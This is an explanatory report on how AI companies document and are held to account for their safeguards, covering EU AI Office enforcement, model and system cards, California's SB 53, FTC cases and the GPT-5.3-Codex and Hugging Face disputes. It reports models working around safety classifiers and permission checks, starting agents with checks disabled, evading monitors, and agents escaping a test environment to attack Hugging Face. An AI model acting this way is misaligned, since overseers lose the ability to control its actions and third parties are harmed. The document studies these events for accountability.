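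The question about changes is a good test of the earlier documents, because the AI Office can compare a company's answer with the framework and model report that the Office already held before the incident. The old text was wrong if it listed a control that the company has only now added. If the company has fixed a weakness that the old text didn't mention, the company missed it in its risk assessment.

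By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

An investigation would face a legal difficulty because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but Constantin reports that lawyers dispute this. If the lawyers are right, a provider's legal duty to describe its safeguards would matter least during testing, which is when these models did their damage. The incidents also concern how the companies contained models under test, so they are poor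 evidence about the filters that ordinary customers encounter.

### Whether the AI Office can check what providers write

In November three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and evaluation results. They also urge the Commission to follow up its information requests with its other powers where necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

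The objection is correct that the provider writes the documents. The provider also chooses the tests, grades the answers, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. Outside evaluators reduce the reliance on the provider, but the provider usually decides what access they get.

Under Article 92, the AI Office doesn't have to take the provider's word. If a model report gave a miss rate for the biology filter, the office could obtain access to the product with its safeguards on and check the figure with its own requests. The test could also show whether the filter works only in English.

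The office cannot check every claim by sending requests to the model. It cannot tell from a model's answers how much computing power its training took, so it would need records, which also come from the provider. It could use test requests to learn how quickly staff deal with flagged accounts only if it arranged for the staff not to know they were handling a test.

The letter's criticism is mainly about capacity, on which there is little public evidence. In June 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler, and the European Commission has invited bids for technical help that includes evaluating AI agents. Forty people could test a few models thoroughly but would struggle to retest each one whenever a provider adjusted a filter.

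As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information", which suggests that it had not yet used its evaluation power on OpenAI or Anthropic. Cornelißen reports that by September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Those tests are probably a separate arrangement, because Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model before the AI Office could compel access.

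Compulsory tests might not help the photo-editing firm much, even if they began immediately, because the implementing rules protect confidential information and the firm has no right to see a provider's model report. If the AI Office found a weak safeguard, the firm might not learn of it until the supplier changed the model or the Commission announced a fine.

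## Model cards and system cards

The photo-editing firm has no right to see the report its supplier files with the AI Office, but it can read what the supplier publishes. This is usually a short model card for a downloadable model, and often a system card for a leading commercial one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Both kinds of document are based on a proposal that had little to do with guardrails.

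### How the model card became the system card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, stating its intended uses and giving its test results separately for people of different ages, sexes and skin types. They were concerned about differences that an average score hides. For example, a program that analyses faces can work well overall but badly for older women. They presented the paper at a conference in 2019, so many later writers date the model card to that year.

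*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists nine sections in the proposed card. They cover the model and its intended use, the training and test data, the performance measures and results, the factors that may affect those results, ethical considerations, and final warnings and advice. No section is for safeguards, so a developer would have to mention them under ethical considerations. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), that section covers foreseen risks and how the developer dealt with them. The format suited the models of the time. Mitchell and colleagues wrote sample cards for a smile detector, which needs no filter, and for a program that detects toxic comments. Companies now use programs of the second kind as guardrails, and a card with such a program's error rates for each group would supply much of what the fictional claim "blocks 95% of harmful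 content" leaves out.

Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, which made the card a standard part of its model pages. But the sections on bias, risks and limitations remained optional, and developers often neglect them, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

Meta introduced the system card. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits the company with formalising the idea that risk arises in the whole product, not just the model. Meta published 22 system cards, mostly explaining to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for long technical reports on new models. Microsoft publishes similar documents called "Transparency Notes".

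Google has kept the older name, "model card". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the company's cards as a source of essential information, including known limitations and "mitigation approaches". Google puts the full test results and mitigation plans in separate safety reports. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) also relies on other documents. It describes GPT-5.2's safety measures as "largely the same" as those in two earlier cards, so a customer who wants to know what protects the model has to read all three and work out which measures differ.

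Developers can also publish a card after people have started using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one in spring 2025, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson called the card "forthcoming" on 2 April and that Google still had not published it a week later.

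### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both companies have released newer versions since, but these two cards are recent enough to show current practice. The table compares some of their main statements about safeguards with the facts a reader needs to predict behaviour.

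| Needed fact | Anthropic on Fable 5.1's cyber filter | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A probe screens all traffic; flagged requests go to an older model on "most interfaces" | Monitoring for misaligned behaviour covers all external use in which the model has tools |
| Error rates | Fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but likelier to trigger than Opus 5's safeguards | Scores for the model itself on deliberately difficult cases |
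| Test conditions | Hacking-ability tests used Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off | Jailbreak tests left out the production safeguards; tests for under-18s included the protections for that age group |
| Limits | Jailbreaking is "extremely difficult, though not impossible" | The model can sometimes evade internal monitors when told to commit sabotage |
| Version | Two named configurations of one model | One named model, with a dated change log and appendices on later products |

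Anthropic describes in unusual detail how it made the filter. It collected examples of harmful hacking conversations, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks generated by automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it believes these make widespread abuse possible. A customer could reasonably guess that the filter monitors long coding sessions closely.

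Anthropic doesn't publish hacking-ability scores for Fable 5.1. It explains that the filter fired consistently in all those tests, so the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the work. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. This prediction is clear, and an outsider with an ordinary account could test it, but it holds only for requests that the filter recognises. The tests use undisguised requests for working attacks, whereas a real attacker would disguise the request.

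A miss could have serious consequences. With safeguards off, the same weights produced a full working attack on known flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test set-up lacked some of the browser's usual defences. Anthropic discusses whether people can get past the filter in a separate part of the chapter, which also matters to anyone relying on the prediction about Opus 4.8.

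Anthropic's summary gives no information on false alarms beyond the comparison in the table. A security firm can tell from it that Fable 5.1 will interrupt its staff more often than Opus 5 will, but not whether this means once a day or once a month.

OpenAI publishes far more numbers about refusals, but most of them describe the model without its guardrails. The company runs its main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards to check that the model itself behaves well. This is sensible, because a good filter can hide the fact that a model rarely refuses, as SecureBio found with an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. But it means the results don't measure how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers with its safeguards on. OpenAI acknowledges that its jailbreak section measures only "one layer of robustness" and adds that classifiers and other safeguards make harmful help much harder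 to obtain. It built the harmful-request tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The scores are therefore useful for comparing Astra with its predecessor, but they are a poor guide to how often a customer will see a harmful answer.

Measured resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a web page or document, depends heavily on the test. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of such attacks. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 selected attacks on a version with safeguards enabled and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, as the first figure suggests, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time. The attacks were different, so the gap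 doesn't mean that either result is wrong. But because both figures appear in the same card, someone could quote it accurately and make the model look more or less secure, depending on which figure they chose.

The card also contains a proper measurement of one guardrail. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when they must stop and ask the user for approval, for example before a purchase. It ran a set of deliberately tricky office tasks with and without this policy:

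| Share of tasks with an unintended outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all types | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all types | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, data leaks | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy more than halved the older model's failures but made little overall difference to Astra, which was already more careful. The sentence "our agent asks for approval before consequential actions" would describe both products equally well. Readers can tell what the guardrail contributes only because OpenAI tested each model with and without it.

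Both companies disclose unflattering facts. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that, during monitored internal use, Mythos 5.1 was found working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few other cases, the model started other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic says all these cases together made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure includes only detected cases, and Anthropic says in the same summary that the model may be harder to monitor than earlier ones.

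OpenAI's change log has six entries for September alone. In one, the company corrected Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the test. In others, it added appendices on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on always-on agents called dots. Anyone who cites "the GPT-6 Astra System Card" therefore needs to give the date of the version and name the product they mean.

### What researchers count when they grade cards

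Researchers who grade model and system cards can check whether a statement is present, how detailed it is, or whether it is true. Checking whether it is present is the easiest and most common.

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) listed 43 things that a model's documentation should explain, drawn mainly from 26 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. They then checked ten Hugging Face model cards for each item. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five were for models that were trending in early 2025. Between them, the praised cards covered 13 of the 43 items and the trending ones 11. The original model card template calls for only 20 of the items, so a card could follow it fully and still omit the rest.

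The cards documented safety measures particularly badly. Only one praised card and none of the trending ones explained any measure for making the model robust or reducing harm. Puhlfürß and colleagues' example describes how the developer tested for harmful output, which is useful to know but isn't a guardrail. None of the ten cards explained how the developer protected the model against outside threats. Ten cards are too few to support percentages for Hugging Face as a whole, and one researcher did most of the coding, so the study is better evidence of what even well-regarded cards leave out.

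In a larger study, Chae and colleagues took the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and searched their cards for terms from a US government list of AI risks. All but two models had a card. Terms about information security appeared in 288 cards, terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in 256, and terms about harmful bias in 183.

This method detects only whether a term appears in a card. The same term could appear whether the developer reports a careful test, gives a general warning or admits to having tested nothing. Chae and colleagues also examined the wording and found that safety sections often consist of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of what the developer tested or when the model fails.

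The study found that the number of safety terms in a card depended heavily on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google had many, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation, so a developer's habits seem to determine what its cards contain, however many people rely on the model. But all 500 models were already very popular, so the study can't show whether obscure models have worse cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards, found that having a card had a moderate effect on downloads. If so, developers of little-known models have a commercial reason to write one, even if that reason fades once a model is famous.

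The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies using everything they disclose, including their cards. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each with notes on what would count as sufficient disclosure. Some companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for six others. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

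Companies changed less than the fall in the average suggests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter. They also added four companies, which averaged 21.5, while the nine they had scored before averaged about 49. Some of the decline was still real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power its training used, but did not in 2025.

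For safeguards, Wan and colleagues check whether a company lists the measures it adds in the later stages of training, links each to a risk, tests their effect and publishes the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the test. Separate indicators cover protection against attacks in the company's own products and the tools it offers to other developers. These indicators reward detailed descriptions as well as the presence of a description, and the one on repeating tests comes close to measuring whether the descriptions are true, because it rewards companies that let others check. But a company could earn the point for testing its safeguards even if the result it published were terrible or wrong. Wan and colleagues also found that companies which prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering.

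The STREAM standard of McCaslin and colleagues is narrower than the index. It sets out what a report of a chemical or biological test should state, and it grades the report's detail. Parts of OpenAI's jailbreak section, which includes biological requests, would do well by such a standard because OpenAI states that the production safeguards were off and prints 95% confidence intervals. However, the section does not give the miss rate of the product that customers use.

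None of these four methods involves running a system to see whether its description is true.

### Models that anyone can download

A card for a downloadable model can be accurate on the day of release and wrong for most later users. Suppose the card for an image model lists four safeguards. The developer removed abusive pictures from the training data, trained the model to refuse certain requests, wrote a separate program that checks finished pictures, and employs staff who review suspicious accounts on its website. A photo-editing firm then downloads the model and runs it on its own server.

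The download does not include the staff, and the checking program protects the firm's customers only if the firm installs it and leaves it on. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) write in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that where others run an open model, content moderation "is not feasible", safety filters are vulnerable, and users can easily reverse safety training.

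Clean training data protects less than it seems to. Kale and colleagues trained image generators on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, but none of blonde people in glasses. The generators could still produce one. They also cite a study in which Cretu and colleagues used glasses as a stand-in for nudity and removed 94% of the images of children from the training data. The model could still generate children wearing glasses. A developer could therefore truthfully write that its training data contained no sexual images of children, but the model might still be able to make them by combining things it learned separately.

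These experiments used harmless substitutes because generating the real material carries legal risk. According to Kale and colleagues, developers either test substitutes or avoid such tests for the same reason. A card therefore usually can't include a directly measured miss rate for this harm. Readers can at most ask the developer to explain which substitute it tested and why the result should carry over to the real material.

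Chae and colleagues warn that a card's safety information gets lost when people retrain a downloaded model and publish the result as a new one. They also point out that many developers train their models partly on the output of someone else's, so a model's tendency to refuse certain requests may come from a company not named in its card. The original developer usually can't monitor what happens after a download, and its rules for users may have little legal force. Only 21.2% of the 500 models had a usage policy in their card or licence, and most came with permissive software licences that don't allow developers to ban particular uses.

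Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for such models. The developer would use it to name the models that influenced this one and report how it behaved under realistic attempts at misuse, including known failures. To cover guardrails, the developer would also need to state which safeguards are in the weights, which come as separate software and which exist only on its own service. The company that runs the model would have to write its own description, because nobody else knows which safeguards it kept.

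Claims about trained refusals are easier to check for downloadable models than for a service like ChatGPT, whose owner can change it at any time. Once a firm has downloaded a model, the weights on its server don't change unless the firm changes them, and anyone can test an identical copy without asking the developer.

### Whether cards are worth writing

Developers can put almost anything in a card. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says that the company's safeguards "are able to curtail a majority of the risk". A majority could mean 51% or 99%, and the sentence doesn't specify what to count. The claim is less useful than the tests the card then describes to support it, which measure how often the model refuses requests for help with serious crimes.

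Developers also choose which results to publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of leading models rarely publish results on standard tests of responsible behaviour. Without a common set of tests, a company can pick the ones its model does well on, and readers can't easily compare models. Chae and colleagues accept that developers have an incentive to report selectively, and suggest that outside audits and checks by platforms such as Hugging Face would help.

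Outside experts contribute to some cards, but their task is often narrower than readers may assume. Anthropic ran most of the tests for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, and Anthropic included its findings in the card. METR added that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its findings therefore do not verify the card's chapters on filters.

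A more general objection is that disclosure often fails to help the people it is meant for, as with privacy notices that few people read. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of model cards are mostly technical people who can use the information. That may be true of the photo-editing firm. It is less convincing for a school, which would have to find the relevant facts about a homework helper in a 200-page report on the underlying model.

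Supporters of cards argue that writing one makes a developer think about questions it might otherwise skip. The evidence for this is thin but encouraging. When the index's researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, some companies set up internal procedures to answer, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Public scores probably contributed to this. The following year, only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, which suggests that the habit doesn't last without pressure.

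The better argument for cards is that they create a record outsiders can use. The best example is Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5, which quietly worsened answers about developing rival models. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic estimated in the card that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* contrasts it with the filters for biology and hacking, which annoy users but at least notify them when triggered. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers protested. The disclosure was only a few sentences in a very long document, but it led to a change in the product without any regulator having checked it or any index having scored it.

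Critics can also use a system card against the company that published it. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, became central to a dispute over whether the company had followed its own safety framework.

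## When a published description becomes a legal promise

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a few weeks after California had made developers' safety frameworks legally binding, so the argument over its system card was also about whether the company had broken the law. American states have two main ways to hold a developer to what it writes about its safeguards. A few have passed laws about the most advanced models. States and the federal government can also use consumer-protection law, which treats a false safety claim about any product as deception.

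### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to companies that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties.

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the framework must explain how the company assesses its models for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects its systems against attack and governs itself. The company must review the framework every year. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, so the law doesn't cover a filter against bullying.

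The developer must also publish a transparency report on each new model, including the results of the risk assessments, the role of any outside evaluators and the steps the company took to follow its framework. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a system card that contains this information is enough. System cards, which OpenAI and Anthropic used to publish by choice, can therefore now fulfil a legal duty.

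Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company could probably use these grounds to withhold a miss rate, as with the summaries under the EU's code.

SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the ban covers statements about catastrophic risk by any developer of advanced models, and statements by large developers about their frameworks. It doesn't apply to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". If a manager said that a filter covered all traffic, and sincerely believed it but never asked the engineers, the statement might have been made in good faith but not have been reasonable.

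Suppose a developer writes in its framework that classifiers check every biology request to its best model, when in fact they skip requests sent through the API. The developer has failed to follow its framework and may also have made a false statement. If it had written only that it applies "appropriate" filters, the state would struggle to prove either.

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators had cut this from $10 million and added the good-faith exception at the same stage. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the fine deters very little. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises and often accuses the companies of breaking them, but the fine is indeed small relative to a large AI company's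 revenue. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year at the time, so $1 million was about 26 minutes' worth. The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover is far higher for a company of that size.

The state also has to find out about a violation. SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

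New York's RAISE Act likewise requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has also passed a version. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the New York and Illinois requirements as stronger than California's. But California and New York both let developers decide what to promise.

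### False safety claims under consumer law

SB 53 would not help a parent who relied on a claim about a bullying filter, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act on such claims. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. States have similar laws.

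In July 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney's office brought a case of this kind against NGL Labs, whose anonymous messaging app was popular with teenagers. NGL had advertised "world class AI content moderation" and told users that it filtered out bullying. The authorities alleged that this was false. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to under-18s. The settlement also resolved other allegations, including that NGL had sent users fake messages to sell subscriptions, so it is unclear what the moderation claim alone would have cost.

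Two months later Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. But it agreed that for five years, whenever it advertised such a figure, it would either explain what the figure meant and how it had calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to assess the claim. That explanation would give readers much of what they need to interpret an error rate.

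In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its classifier for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the classifier was only 53% accurate on general text because the underlying model had been built to judge academic writing. If so, the claim may have been wrong mainly about the kinds of text it covered, since the same tool could do much better on student essays than on the web pages its customers wanted to check.

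These three cases ended in settlements, which don't bind other courts as a judgment might, but they show that authorities will treat a description of a filter as an advertising claim and ask for the evidence behind it. Specific claims are the most open to challenge. NGL could have defended "world class" as puffery, the legal term for boasting that no sensible customer takes literally, but it could not have defended its claim that the filter removed bullying that way. Pieces and Workado had published numbers, which are also too specific to count as puffery.

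### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on one table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table lists levels of dangerous capability, with the risks at each level in one column and the safeguards in another. OpenAI treated this coding model as its first to reach the "High" level in cybersecurity, at which a model could, for example, automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company wasn't certain the model could do this but could not rule it out.

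The safeguards column has four entries for a model at this level. Two, on protecting the model from theft and helping cyberdefenders, played no part in the dispute. Another requires safeguards against misuse before outsiders get the model, and OpenAI described these in detail. It reported, for example, that in a deliberately difficult test its second-stage monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged.

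The disputed entry requires High-standard safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Such safeguards are meant to stop a model that deceives or sabotages its own developer. The entry contains no condition about the model's other abilities.

OpenAI found the condition in the neighbouring column, on risks, where it had written that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines this capability as carrying out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

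A second table, about risks that OpenAI is still researching, has a row for long-range autonomy. The listed response is to require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is at the High level in any of the main categories. This clause also has two possible readings. OpenAI could say that it applies only to models with long-range autonomy, because that is the row's subject. Someone reading only the words would conclude that any High model needs the report.

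Reading the disputed entry literally, the Midas Project argued that the model was High in cybersecurity, that OpenAI used it internally, and that the company didn't appear to have put the required safeguards in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group also argued OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led the rankings for completing tasks unaided. The group said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

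OpenAI published its clarification in the system card on the day it released the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53, because the model had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests and the company's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

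In the same part of the card, OpenAI admits that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which it said would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal risks. It also admits that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, most of the evidence against OpenAI comes from OpenAI's own disclosures.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The risks column gives only one reason for guarding against misalignment, and that reason depends on autonomy. If a model isn't autonomous enough to be dangerous, the safeguard would be pointless. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it might make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. OpenAI used this argument as a reason for not needing a safeguards report, but its inclusion in the list suggests that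 it belonged inside the report, with evidence for the advisory group to review.

OpenAI also assumed the model had the cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule it out, but assumed the model lacked the autonomy capability because it had no evidence of it. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that even if OpenAI's reading of the clause is right, a company that can't rule out a High level of autonomy should treat the model as having it.

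The test results in the card are inconclusive. In simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". However, Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

Mowshowitz and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, both found the clause unambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny to Nolan that it was investigating. The question came up again in July, after other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. The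 attack was the kind of event that the risks column describes, but it isn't evidence of what the clause meant in February.

### Whether an ambiguous description can be adequate

Nearly every sentence is ambiguous about something, but the ambiguity often doesn't matter. If a company promises to answer appeals "within two working days", a user may not know whether a local holiday counts, but will still expect an answer within a week. An ambiguous description is adequate if every reasonable reading leads to the same prediction about the case in question.

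OpenAI's clause failed this test because it had two readings, only one of which required the company to guard against misalignment before using GPT-5.3-Codex widely among its staff. A careful outsider who read the framework in January would probably have expected those safeguards. When they were missing, the outsider could not show that OpenAI had broken its word, because OpenAI could point to the other reading. The clause may have accurately described what OpenAI intended, but it was not sufficient.

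The FTC's policy statement and SB 53 treat ambiguous claims differently. Under the FTC's statement, a seller whose claim has two meanings to reasonable customers is liable if one of them is false, even if the seller meant the true one. Under SB 53, a company that sincerely and reasonably intended the true meaning has a defence against the charge of making a misleading statement. That defence applies only to statements and doesn't excuse a company from following its framework, so if the attorney general sued over GPT-5.3-Codex, a court would still have to decide what the framework required.

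### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its first page. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public bodies stop a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers the community at large.

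The choice of laws probably reflects a gap in SB 53. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported in August that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI had asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Section 17200 can fill some of the gap because a plaintiff can use it against conduct that no specific law covers.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls several of OpenAI's assurances misleading. According to the complaint, OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout product development, including robust monitoring of its models and test environments secure enough to prevent a breakout. It also assured the public that it kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

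California alleges that the facts were very different:

- Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days.
- The company ignored or missed signs, in the preceding weeks, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.
- It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- It broke its own internal policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
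- It told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on any of this.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes Pusateri as describing an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. These steps may affect what a judge orders OpenAI to do next, but because they came after the attack, they don't answer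 the allegation that its earlier assurances were false.

"Constant oversight" looks like the hardest assurance for OpenAI to defend. If the company learned of a two-day attack from the victim, the phrase was false on almost any reading. "Appropriate safeguards" and "robust monitoring" are much easier to defend, because OpenAI could argue that a robust system can still miss something. The state may also have to explain how customers were misled, since someone paying for ChatGPT could have received exactly the product OpenAI described.

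The suit, like the European Commission's questions about the same attack, concerns safeguards during testing, not the filters in ChatGPT. California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while it experiments. A victory for the state could still affect how companies describe their released products, because the court may have to decide whether words like "robust" and "appropriate" are specific enough to be deceptive.

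Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI pay civil penalties, change its practices, and give up any profits from the risky ones. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order about how it tests its models could matter far more than a $1 million fine.

### Why binding promises may be vaguer

A company that knows a court may enforce its framework has a reason to promise less, since it can't break a framework that requires nothing specific. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke the law, but concedes that a penalty would punish it for making good commitments and for being honest that it hadn't met them.

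OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is consistent with this worry. OpenAI designates this document as its framework under SB 53. The older framework remains in use, but OpenAI describes it as the company's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

| | *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant cyber level | "High" | "Tier 2", with a similar definition |
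| What the level triggers | Specified kinds of safeguard, including some against misalignment | "Appropriate" mitigations, adapted to the model and its release |
| Use inside the company | Safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models that get round oversight |

The newer document contains one firm commitment, which is not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed the levels OpenAI decides are acceptable. The clause at the centre of the February dispute could hardly cause trouble as the newer document words it, because a company can nearly always argue that its mitigations were appropriate.

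Anthropic divided its promises in a similar way shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to Gallagher, it kept its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document and wrote a much thinner one for the law. The thinner document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Precise promises can therefore distort a company's test results as well as its wording, although Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to that pressure.

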